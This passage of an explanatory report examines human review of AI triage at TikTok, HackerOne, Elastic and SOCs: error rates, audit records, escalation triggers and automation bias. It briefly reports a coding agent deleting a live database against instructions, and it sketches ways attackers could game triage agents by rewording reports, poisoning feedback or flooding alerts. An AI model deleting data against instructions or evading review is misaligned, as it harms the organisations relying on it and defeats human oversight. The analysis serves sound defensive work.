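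The people who bring cases to outside bodies are even less typical. Three groups that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. These groups know the rules and look for posts that break them. Their success shows that platforms left up many posts that the Centre judged to break the rules, but it does not show that 68% or 70% of all hate speech decisions are wrong.

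The formula also depends on every complaint being decided correctly. A platform may uphold a wrong decision because the employee reviewing the complaint defers to the first decision, or reverse a reasonable one because a different employee reads the rule more generously. A reversal can also follow from new information, in which case both decisions can be correct. For example, a shop may remove a product because a safety document is missing, then restore it when the seller supplies the document.

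A reversal rate for all complaints does not measure how well software performs, because people made some of the original decisions. Article 15 of the act requires platforms to publish the number of reversed decisions and, separately, indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. It does not require them to report how many of the reversed decisions were automated.

### TikTok's stated accuracy

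TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show a large gap between the error rate of its automated moderation and the rate at which it reversed decisions after complaints. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU, 93.8% of them automatically with no prior human review. TikTok says that 97.6% of the automated decisions proved accurate, which implies an error rate of 2.4%, but it reversed its original decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on in the same period.

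Both percentages can be true, but the underlying counts differ. An error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, whereas TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. Some of those reversals must involve decisions other than automated removals. Users can also complain about suspended accounts, reduced visibility and reports that led to no action, and people made some of the original decisions.

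The meaning of the 97.6% figure also depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If reviewers rechecked a random sample, the figure estimates the accuracy of all automated removals under those reviewers' reading of the rules. If TikTok counted a removal as accurate unless someone successfully appealed it, the figure includes mistakes that users did not contest among the accurate removals.

Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. This is about a tenth of the EU reversal rate, mainly because it is a share of all removals rather than of contested decisions. It is not an error rate, since wrongly removed videos stay down if nobody appeals.

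Although almost 94% of TikTok's removals are automated, the rest may account for a large share of its reversals. They still number about 7 million and may include the hardest cases. If TikTok reversed 1% of the automated removals and 10% of the others, the others would account for about 40% of the reversals. Software's share of the work keeps growing. In the first half of 2026, software made 94.1% of removals without human review, and TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

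Platforms could publish the missing split, because each statement of reasons must already say whether the platform used automation, but these statements would first have to be reliable. Papaevangelou and Votta cite earlier research that found X, formerly Twitter, reported only manual moderation in its statements of reasons while acknowledging in its transparency reports that it used automated tools.

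## How disagreements are recorded and passed to a person

When software and a reviewer disagree, an organization can find out later who was right only if it saved enough information at the time. Many logs record only the outcome. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, note that an entry such as "Alice approved" does not show what Alice approved or which version of the rules applied. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares existing log formats, including one for medical audits, and finds none that combines a decision's context, logic and timing with any human override.

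### What a record needs

The software's verdict has to be recorded and locked before the reviewer opens the item. Otherwise the log can omit an error that the software corrects when an analyst questions it, as happened with the South Florida assistant.

The record should also show whether the reviewer saw the software's verdict before reaching her own. The case fields Elastic describes hold both verdicts and the analyst's reason, but none shows whether the analyst had already read the AI's comment. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, fixes the order by making reviewers finish their own assessment before showing the AI's beside it.

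A link to a log search is poor evidence because the same search may return different results next month. Bindschaedler and colleagues save a copy of what the reviewer saw, with a hash that would reveal any later change. The reviewer has to write down what she already knew, such as that students on her network often use tunnels, because the copy can't include it.

Elastic changed a model's verdicts by giving it more context, so to identify the software, the record needs the versions of the instructions and of any guide or past cases the model received, as well as the model's name.

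The following record is an invented example for a login alert.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Unfamiliar sign-in to a payroll employee's account, November 3, 2026, 09:12 |
| Why a person received it | Random selection |
| Software's verdict | Benign, confidence 0.86, saved at 09:14 |
| Software's reason | The address belongs to a VPN service the employee has used before |
| Software's evidence | Copy of her sign-ins for the past 30 days |
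| Versions | Model build 3, instructions 12, investigation guide 7, triage policy 4 |
| Did the reviewer see the verdict first? | No, the system displayed it at 09:33 |
| Reviewer's verdict | Malicious, saved at 09:32 by analyst 6 |
| Reviewer's reason | Four minutes after the login, someone set up a rule forwarding her mail to an outside address |
| Reviewer's evidence | Copy of the mailbox log, which the software did not search |
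| Final decision | Malicious, account locked at 09:35 |
| Later outcome | November 4: the employee confirmed by phone that she had not logged in or created the rule |

The outcome shows that the analyst was right, and the two evidence fields show why. The software didn't search the mailbox, so its developers should add that search. If it had found the forwarding rule and still classified the login as benign, they would instead need to fix how it interprets that evidence.

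Most alerts closed as benign will never get an entry in the last row. An organization should count those verdicts as unknown, not correct. When an outcome arrives, it should be added as a new, dated entry, leaving the old verdict in place. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared by people and AI agents, handles corrections this way. It also suggests keeping sensitive material in separate encrypted storage, with only a hash in the permanent log.

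Even with a complete record, a person can approve something without reading it, which CHAP lists among the problems it cannot prevent. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their format by reconstructing records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, not in a working approval system.

### HackerOne's automatic closures

HackerOne now lets AI agents close some bug reports before any person has read them. Lee (2026), who runs the company's triage operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI-driven reports began to arrive in large numbers in February 2026. The third quarter was the busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter.

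Disproving a plausible report is slow. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before, and 24% of them need no fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw does not exist. At that rate, the reports that need no fix take at least 2,400 hours a month, which is the full working time of about 15 engineers.

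HackerOne first responded, from April to June, by using routing software to put the most critical reports at the front of the queue. From July to September, it began requiring researchers to verify their identity before submitting to programs that pay, and it expanded automatic closure of clear spam, duplicates, and reports that were informative or not applicable. Lee says the company added these closures in cohorts, and only after the agents "showed higher accuracy than our baseline". By November, agents were processing close to 50% of all reports, and the company claimed they matched or beat its human analysts on these simpler verdicts.

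According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an agent usually reviews a new report within 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent has "sufficient information and confidence", it can close the report or ask the researcher for more information. It can also forward the report to the team that reproduces flaws, or leave it for a human intake analyst. The analyst sees the agent's assessment while reviewing the report, so agreement between the two is not independent.

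Other triage products leave the decision to a person. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* describes a feature that only recommends an outcome, which staff can accept, edit or reject. Barlow (2026) writes in *The AI impact* that at Intigriti, another bug bounty platform, the AI may suggest that a report looks invalid, but a triager decides.

If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, HackerOne sends it back to a person without requiring the researcher to prove anything first. This rule resembles the EU's ban on letting software alone decide content moderation appeals. The program that received the report can also reopen it at any time. HackenProof, another platform, is stricter about bounties. Its *Policy on Re-Evaluation of Closed Reports* rules out reconsidering the bounty on a report that was closed as informative more than three months ago.

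HackerOne's return path works only if researchers use it, and they may assume the agent was right or decide that arguing isn't worth the time. Ellis warns that a program that wrongly rejects a report can miss the flaw, lose the researcher's goodwill and possibly never hear from the next person who finds it. Closures can also lower a researcher's reputation score, and HackerOne limits how many reports people can submit when their score drops. A wrong closure could therefore keep the same person from reporting later findings.

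The path could also fill with low-quality comments. Barlow quotes Intigriti's head of triage, Lennaert Oudshoorn, on researchers who paste a triager's reply into a language model and send back a very long answer they have probably not read. The triager still has to read it and perhaps test its claims. If commenting is free, people who send AI-written reports can contest every closure with AI-written comments.

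HackerOne hasn't published how it defines accuracy, how many closures it checked, or the error rates of the agents or the analysts. It also hasn't published how often comments lead to a reversal or how often programs reopen reports. Lee doesn't say whether agents close all the reports they process, or whether the people who graded the agents had already seen the agents' verdicts.

The definition of accuracy matters because some errors do far more harm than others. An agent that labels a duplicate as spam unfairly hurts the researcher's reputation, but the program loses nothing. An agent that labels a new flaw as a duplicate may cause it to go unfixed. If agents closed half of the 46,947 submissions that Rice reported for March 2026, and 1% of those closures were valid reports, they would have closed about 235 valid reports that month, and volume has grown since then.

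HackerOne should be able to calculate the missing figures. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, say that the company logs agents' decisions with full audit trails. It could estimate how many valid reports the agents close by having analysts judge a random sample of automatic closures without seeing the agents' verdicts.

### Which items a person sees

An organization that automates part of its triage has to choose which items still go to a person. Each of the usual triggers for human review misses a different group of errors.

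| Trigger | Errors it misses |
|---|---|
| The software reports low confidence | Mistakes it makes with high confidence |
| Two AI reviewers disagree | Mistakes that both make |
| The stakes are high | Serious items that the software rates as minor |
| Someone complains | Mistakes that nobody notices or bothers to contest |
| Random selection | Most mistakes, because the sample is small |

One example policy in CHAP combines several triggers for review. A person fully reviews every item of high or critical importance, and every other item where the software's confidence is below 0.70. Of the remaining items, those between 0.70 and 0.85 get a spot check, and the rest get little or no review. CHAP leaves each organization to find out what a model's confidence score means in practice. The score can be useless, as it was for the small model in Canale's tests that always reported 0.9.

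Disagreement between AI reviewers, as in Elastic's adversarial review of bug reports, is a signal that relies less on a model's assessment of itself. But reviewers that use the same model or the same incomplete evidence tend to make the same mistakes, as the five agent designs in ALERT-BENCH sometimes did.

Rules based on stakes usually rely on a severity rating, which may come from the software or from the person who submitted the report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the software company's staff to check HackerOne's triage queue for reports rated critical or high whenever their own queue is empty. This check can keep an important report from waiting a long time, but not if the person who submitted it rated it too low. Staff who lower a critical rating must leave a note explaining why.

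Some approval rules depend only on the stakes of taking action. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires a named person to approve severe or hard-to-reverse actions and an analyst to countersign those of medium impact. It lets agents do triage without approval because it treats triage as reversible. An analyst can reopen a dismissed alert, but has no reason to do so unless something else reveals the attack.

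Complaints work much better for bug reports than for security alerts, where usually only the attacker knows about the mistake.

Random selection finds few errors but helps people estimate how many the other triggers miss. Suppose software closes 100,000 items, 2,000 of them wrongly. It reports low confidence on 10,000, which include 1,200 of the errors. If people also check a random 5% of the other 90,000, they will make 4,500 checks and find about 40 of the remaining 800 errors. Multiplying that count by 20 gives a good estimate of how many errors the low-confidence trigger missed.

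This calculation works only if the record includes what triggered each review. In the example, people reviewed 14,500 items and found about 1,240 errors, or 8.6%. A team that forgot why it had reviewed those items might mistake 8.6% for the software's error rate, which was really 2%.

Before relying on any trigger, a team can run the software in what CHAP calls shadow mode, where it records its output but does not deliver it. People decide every case as usual, and the team compares their answers with the software's afterward. In CHAP's next stage, trial mode, the software delivers its output and people review all of it. A low override rate in trial mode is weaker evidence than agreement in shadow mode, because reviewers may be copying the software's answers.

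### Routing by patterns of disagreement

A more elaborate trigger uses the reasons AI reviewers give as well as their verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether disagreement among AI agents predicts which posts people will disagree about. They used a public collection of English posts, released in 2022, that keeps each annotator's rating of how hateful a post is. They used 200 posts to train a comparison method, 200 to choose thresholds, and another 1,000 for testing.

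Five agents judged each post. All ran on GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, but each had instructions to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent voted to keep or remove the post and explained its vote. Software then converted the explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averaged the similarity of all ten pairs of explanations. The researchers counted the agents as agreeing if at least four voted the same way, and their reasons as similar if the average similarity was at least 0.72.

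This sorts the posts into four groups. Human disagreement measures how widely the annotators' ratings of a post varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' votes | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three against two | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Three against two | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

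People disagreed most about posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. One such post complained that unnamed people were "destroying everything we built". The agents identified the same degrading language and political context. Those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it.

The researchers then tried to identify the quarter of posts that people disagreed on most. They compared their method with six others, using F1 and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen post from that quarter above one from the rest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

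| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of votes and reasons | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Difference between the agents' reasons | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Variety of meaning in ten answers from one model | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Consistency of ten verdicts from one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |

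The pattern of votes and reasons did better than every method that needed no training data, and about as well as the trained classifier. Stated confidence, probably the easiest trigger to set up, did worst. The differences are moderate, since sending every post to a person would already give an F1 of 0.40. F1 was similar with two other models, at 0.57 and 0.58. When all five agents had identical instructions, the pattern of votes and reasons did no better than measuring the difference between their reasons alone.

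The method is less convincing as a way to save work. The agents split three against two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that sent every split to a person would automate less than a quarter of its decisions. If it sent only the 127 splits where the agents gave similar reasons, reviewers would see at most about half of the 250 most disputed posts.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the agents reach the same verdict for similar reasons. However, people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. The agents agreed for similar reasons on only 41 posts, so a larger test could give a different result. Still, this finding gives little support for treating such cases as the safest to automate.

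The study also measures disagreement among people rather than errors by the software. If every annotator would keep a post and all five agents would remove it, this trigger would miss the mistake. A post that does reach a person may have no settled answer, in which case a single moderator's verdict would add one more opinion. A platform might do better to send such posts to several moderators, or to the staff who write the rule. Wawer and Chudziak have not yet tested the method with professional moderators.

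### Learning from overrides

An override often contains the answer the reviewer preferred, so it is more useful for improving software than a bare rejection. CHAP's records include the original output, each change and the reason for it. They can also mark whether the reviewer reworded the software's decision or replaced it. Frequent rewording suggests that the software's explanations are poor, while frequent replacement suggests that its decisions are. If reviewers keep overriding the same rule, the rule may be unclear.

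Developers can use these records in several ways. Sophos trains its classifier on analysts' decisions, Elastic gives its agents recent cases, and Chen and colleagues have a language model rewrite a triage guide. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest turning recurring corrections into automatic checks. They also used the saved records in their translation data to trace extra disagreement to one rule that skipped human review. The rule's developers could then narrow it.

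All of these methods can copy reviewers' mistakes. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), analysts from one SOC judged the same queue of alerts without seeing any model's scores. One escalated 62% of the alerts, another 24% and a third 17%, and their agreement was close to chance. Software that learned from the most cautious analyst would escalate more than three times as many alerts as software that learned from the least cautious. CHAP warns against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

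Like complaints about false alarms, reviewers' overrides can push triage software toward dismissing more items, because reviewers rarely see the attacks it dismisses and so rarely correct those mistakes. Confirmed outcomes, staged attacks and random checks of closed items can supply some of the missing corrections.

AI that relies on past decisions can preserve outdated standards. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* presents it as an advantage that AI can keep applying the judgment of reviewers who have left the company. That helps while their reasons still hold, but the company may have changed its products or decided to accept less risk. Chen and colleagues found that their guide for credential theft correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from programs included in its training, but only 47.4% of those from new programs.

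Their retraining uses only recent decisions, which may include too few real attacks to test a new guide well. A team could keep older attacks as test cases after checking that each would still count as a threat.

Bindschaedler and colleagues set a stricter rule for reusing individual decisions. The system may reuse an approval only if the policy version is the same and the new case matches the old one on every point the organization has defined as relevant. Each reuse creates a new record that must point back to a human decision or an approved automation rule, never to another reused decision, so that software can't treat its own copies as precedents. They also argue that a high agreement rate is not enough to justify a new automation rule, and that the rule should state which cases it covers and which failures it does not check for.

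People who submit reports can also try to influence what the software learns. HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise* advertises that the company's triage system "learns from the submissions it processes". Singh and Prins say that HackerOne does not use confidential customer or researcher data to train or improve language models. Both statements can be true if the system learns in other ways, such as by looking up how a program handled similar reports. Lee says that when researchers dispute a decision, their feedback is one of the biggest sources of better accuracy, so the researchers who complain most have the most influence.

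Someone could exploit this by submitting many slightly different reports, watching which ones the agent closes within minutes, and adjusting the wording until one gets through. Flooding a program with false reports of one type of flaw would be more damaging. If the software requires more evidence for types that reviewers rarely accept, as Elastic's does, it might then reject a real report of that type. Similarly, an intruder could repeatedly set off harmless alerts in a SOC until the recent history makes the real attack look routine.

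These attacks are hypothetical, but Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody manipulates their training labels, so their results do not show how well the system would resist such attacks. HackerOne's identity checks make it harder to run many accounts, but they do not apply to programs that pay no bounties. A team can also limit how much any one submitter affects acceptance rates, and test each update on reproduced flaws and staged attacks that no outsider supplied.

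## Whether a human should have the final say

Some organizations promise that a person will approve every decision their software recommends. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. Reviewers see the cases in which the software is wrong.
2. They have time to examine those cases.
3. They reach their own judgment instead of adopting the software's.
4. Their verdict is more accurate than the software's, or they can answer for it in a way that software cannot.

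Human approval catches mistakes before they do harm if all four conditions hold. It adds cost and delay but corrects few mistakes when reviewers never see them, lack time, or copy the software's answer.

### Do reviewers see the mistakes?

Having humans approve every decision has a clear advantage over having them check only what the software escalates, because they also see what it dismisses. But "every decision" often covers only the cases that pass an earlier filter. Elastic's engineers decide on every bug report that reaches them, but only after HackerOne's AI has screened the submissions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that competent reviewers are not enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. Its experiment tested how one model routed cases in one task and did not observe any reviewers.

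A reviewer can also open the right case and miss the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. An analyst who checks only an address's reputation could similarly miss an attack from a rented cloud server.

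Defenders of full approval can reply that people should review every filter's output, with the evidence attached. That would expose more mistakes, but reviewers would have more items to check and would spend longer on each one.

### Do they have time?

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*, a survey of 282 security leaders found that 40% of alerts are never investigated and that 57% of companies suppress detection rules to reduce the load. Security vendors, who had a reason to emphasize the problem, paid for the SANS paper and ran the survey. The SANS arithmetic is correct, though, since 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each take 750 hours, or nearly 94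 eight-hour shifts.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. According to the paper, this is likely where anyone can submit material easily, review capacity grows slowly, and reviewers or their employers are blamed for errors. Bug bounty programs fit this description well.

One way to make human review manageable is to reduce the volume. A bug bounty program can limit how many reports each person submits, but a security operations center (SOC) cannot limit how many attacks it faces. Another way is to make each review faster. Elastic says an investigation that took 30 minutes by hand takes its SOC agents under three minutes. An analyst who relies on the agents' evidence can decide much sooner, but her decision then depends on the agents having searched in the right places.

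### Do they judge independently?

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure independence. The formula concerns software that writes code and a verifier that checks it, but it also works for triage. Let b be the probability that the software gets an item wrong, and t the probability that the reviewer misses that mistake. Both vary from item to item. The share of items on which a mistake gets past both is

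undetected mistakes = (average b × average t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if reviewers tend to miss mistakes on the same items that the software gets wrong. Suppose the software is wrong on 10% of items and reviewers' average miss rate is 20%. If the two are unrelated, 2% of items end up wrong. If reviewers miss half of the software's actual mistakes, 5% of items end up wrong. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 2.5, and it would be 1 for a fully independent reviewer.

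A similar calculation for Microsoft's phishing trial gives a ratio of 2.7. Bono reports that analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts who did not see the verdict missed 17%. Both groups judged emails from the same set, so the ratio reflects the verdict's influence rather than the emails' difficulty.

Having reviewers decide first helps only if they keep their correct answers afterward. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the wrong changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

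The best reply is that trained people are better at resisting bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* also notes that three of the studies that found automation bias tested experts on their real work, and that these three found much weaker evidence of it. But Bono's analysts were professionals too, and the agent's wrong verdicts still misled them.

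### Are people and AI together more accurate?

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in many fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, *Humans and AI*, 2024).

They measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with, as in two tasks from one of the experiments:

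| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these results are directly relevant to human approval.

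The average effect in the meta-analysis is less certain than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Most of the AI tested was also older, non-generative software.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied widely between experiments.

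Teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a person who looks up information unavailable to the software may add more than one who repeats its work. SANS Institute cites research suggesting that hybrid teams outperform both people alone and AI alone by roughly 25%, which is hard to reconcile with either meta-analysis.

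Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because the two made different errors. Pooling several opinions differs from asking one person to approve the software's answer, which can make that person's errors more like the software's.

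Bono's trial is the most direct test for triage. The numbers below come from applying its published error rates to 100 emails, 20 of them malicious, and assuming that the agent's precision and recall are both 80%.

| Who decides | Malicious emails caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16 | 4 |
| Analysts, on emails the agent flags | 14 | 2 |
| Analysts, on every email, after seeing the agent's verdict | 16 | 13 |
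| Analysts without the agent | 16 | 29 |

When analysts had the final say on every email, they caught no more attacks than the agent alone and tripled the false alarms. They caught about two of the four malicious emails that the agent had cleared, but cleared about two that it had correctly flagged.

These analysts judged another company's emails, and the pay scheme encouraged them to flag doubtful ones. Analysts who know their own organization might do better. The trial still shows that requiring a person's approval can add errors.

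### Who answers for a mistake?

An organization may want a person to be responsible even if people are no more accurate than the software. Ghanem argues that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not allow organizations to delegate accountability to a machine. People must therefore decide what the software should do, answer for the results and be able to stop it, but these duties do not require them to approve each action.

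In one of Ghanem's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions not to change anything. The head of the company that made the agent answered publicly for the failure, despite not having approved the deletion. The company then separated test data from live data and improved its ability to restore deleted files. Those measures would work even if a reviewer were careless.

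Requiring human approval can conceal who is in control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but give reviewers too little time, evidence or authority to change the outcome. An analyst who approves hundreds of alerts a day may take the blame for missing an attack she had no realistic chance of catching.

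One argument for having a person approve each decision is that people may work more carefully when they expect to justify it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. This supports making reviewers explain the decisions they examine closely, but an organization could require that for only a sample of decisions.

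### What SOC practitioners would delegate

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations what they would let LLMs do. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. The group included seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test defenses by attacking them) and six managers or security chiefs.

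The participants listed possible uses for LLMs and rated each for impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow and had to argue against it. Finally, they rated five risks, including invented information and over-reliance. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation, and two of them independently coded every interview.

| Task | Views of the participants |
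|---|---|
| Writing incident reports and summarizing news of threats | Useful and feasible, and already in use at some SOCs |
| Turning plain questions into log searches | Worked well inside some security products, but general models often wrote incorrect searches |
| Triage | Feasible with data on past alerts, but most wanted help instead of automation |
| Detecting unusual activity and raising alarms | Low feasibility, because of unpredictable output and the volume of logs |
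| Responding to incidents automatically | Divided |

One analyst considered automatic response too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of the response to "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within a short time.

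Many participants blamed errors on missing context. One manager's LLM kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers. Someone who knows the backup schedule can dismiss such an alert at once, but so could software if the SOC gave it the schedule.

Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance on LLMs the highest risk rating, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. Practitioners in earlier studies had complained mostly about false alarms. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager predicted that analysts would skip one review, then another, until the LLM was making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted they did not always check the LLM's output.

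Most participants thought LLMs should err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would reduce missed attacks only if analysts kept examining the extra alerts, and false alarms are a main reason analysts stop examining them. Some thought only experts could reliably spot an LLM's errors, but others expected junior staff to benefit most from using one.

The study reports opinions, not measured performance. All 25 interviewees had used LLMs and volunteered to discuss them, most were from Western Europe, and the models improved considerably during the 15 months of interviews. Asking people to rate a list of risks may also have made those risks seem more important. But their preference for assistance matches earlier research described in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026).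 In one 10-month study, 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and data, and seldom to make decisions.

People did not always act on these preferences. Nearly all of Thurner's participants recommended having an LLM look up relevant documents before answering, but only one reported doing so. Many felt competition left them little choice but to adopt LLMs anyway.

### Three positions

Elastic's bug bounty team wants a person to approve every action that affects someone outside the system, such as replying to a researcher or opening a repair ticket. It writes, "We aren't comfortable with an AI system autonomously closing or triaging bug bounty reports." The team thinks AI should do the routine analysis so that engineers can spend their time on judgment.

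HackerOne lets agents close clear cases and sends a report back to a person if the researcher comments. Singh and Prins promise "human accountability for consequential decisions", which leaves open whether closing a report is consequential.

Bono also favors automatically closing emails that the agent judges harmless, which accounted for 83% of the trial's productivity gain. Bono argues that showing these emails to analysts has little benefit because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But analysts who did see them caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent had cleared, which automatic closure would have missed.

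The third position concentrates people's time on high-stakes items and on samples of the rest. Ghanem would set the level of automation for each action by asking five questions:

- How much harm would a mistake do?
- Can someone undo it quickly?
- Must the decision come sooner than a person could review it?
- Can an independent test check the result?
- Can an attacker influence the information behind the decision?

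Under these rules, software could rank alerts without approval. It could also block an address temporarily, within limits that a person set in advance. People would check a sample afterward. A person would approve each scan of a live system. If a serious action has no independent test, the software could only advise.

Ghanem counts alert triage among the tasks that suit more automation, but the detailed examples cover ranking alerts and removing duplicates, not closing them. Judged by the five questions, closing an alert is less suited to automation because a mistake can be serious and hard to notice, and attackers can influence what the alert shows.

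The right position depends on the kind of item, so these positions differ less than they seem to. At Elastic, for example, the bug bounty team rejects automatic closure, but the SOC has decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, according to Musquez.

### Adjusting to the reviewer's workload

Most rules for choosing what a person reviews are based only on the item and the software's confidence. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose also considering how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and would also watch security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices.

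One proposed alert-triage system for submarines would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, without body sensors. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three maneuvers within an hour, would count as a high load, and the system would then handle more low-value alerts itself. It would handle fewer itself when outside communications are active, since they give an attacker a way in. For each alert, the system could handle and log it, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full audit, or contact experts on shore.

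Conklin and colleagues recognize that sending people fewer alerts could make them complacent. They would therefore keep every automatically handled alert for later audit and require people to review a regular sample. They have not tested the system, and they present its central claim as a hypothesis that such data can predict when people review badly. In a SOC, an attacker might exploit a similar rule by flooding analysts with harmless alerts until the software stopped passing on minor ones.

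Forced reviews have some indirect support. Ghanem cites research on other kinds of automation in which experts became less vigilant when a system was consistently right and became more vigilant again when its reliability varied. Ghanem recommends mixing known errors into reviewers' work to keep them alert and measure how many errors they catch. Bono's trial did not test whether regularly planting errors reduces automation bias.

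A related proposal, in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, sets the escalation threshold by cost:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, analysts should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. The researchers tested this threshold only in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of analysts. A simulated analyst that trusted the software too much escalated alerts only when that chance was above 70%, and missed more attacks. The researchers have designed a study with real people but have not run it.

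The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In a busy SOC, each extra alert also delays the others, so a false alarm does more harm as the queue grows. This is a good reason to account for workload, even if nobody has yet shown how best to measure it.

### What five reviewers can cover

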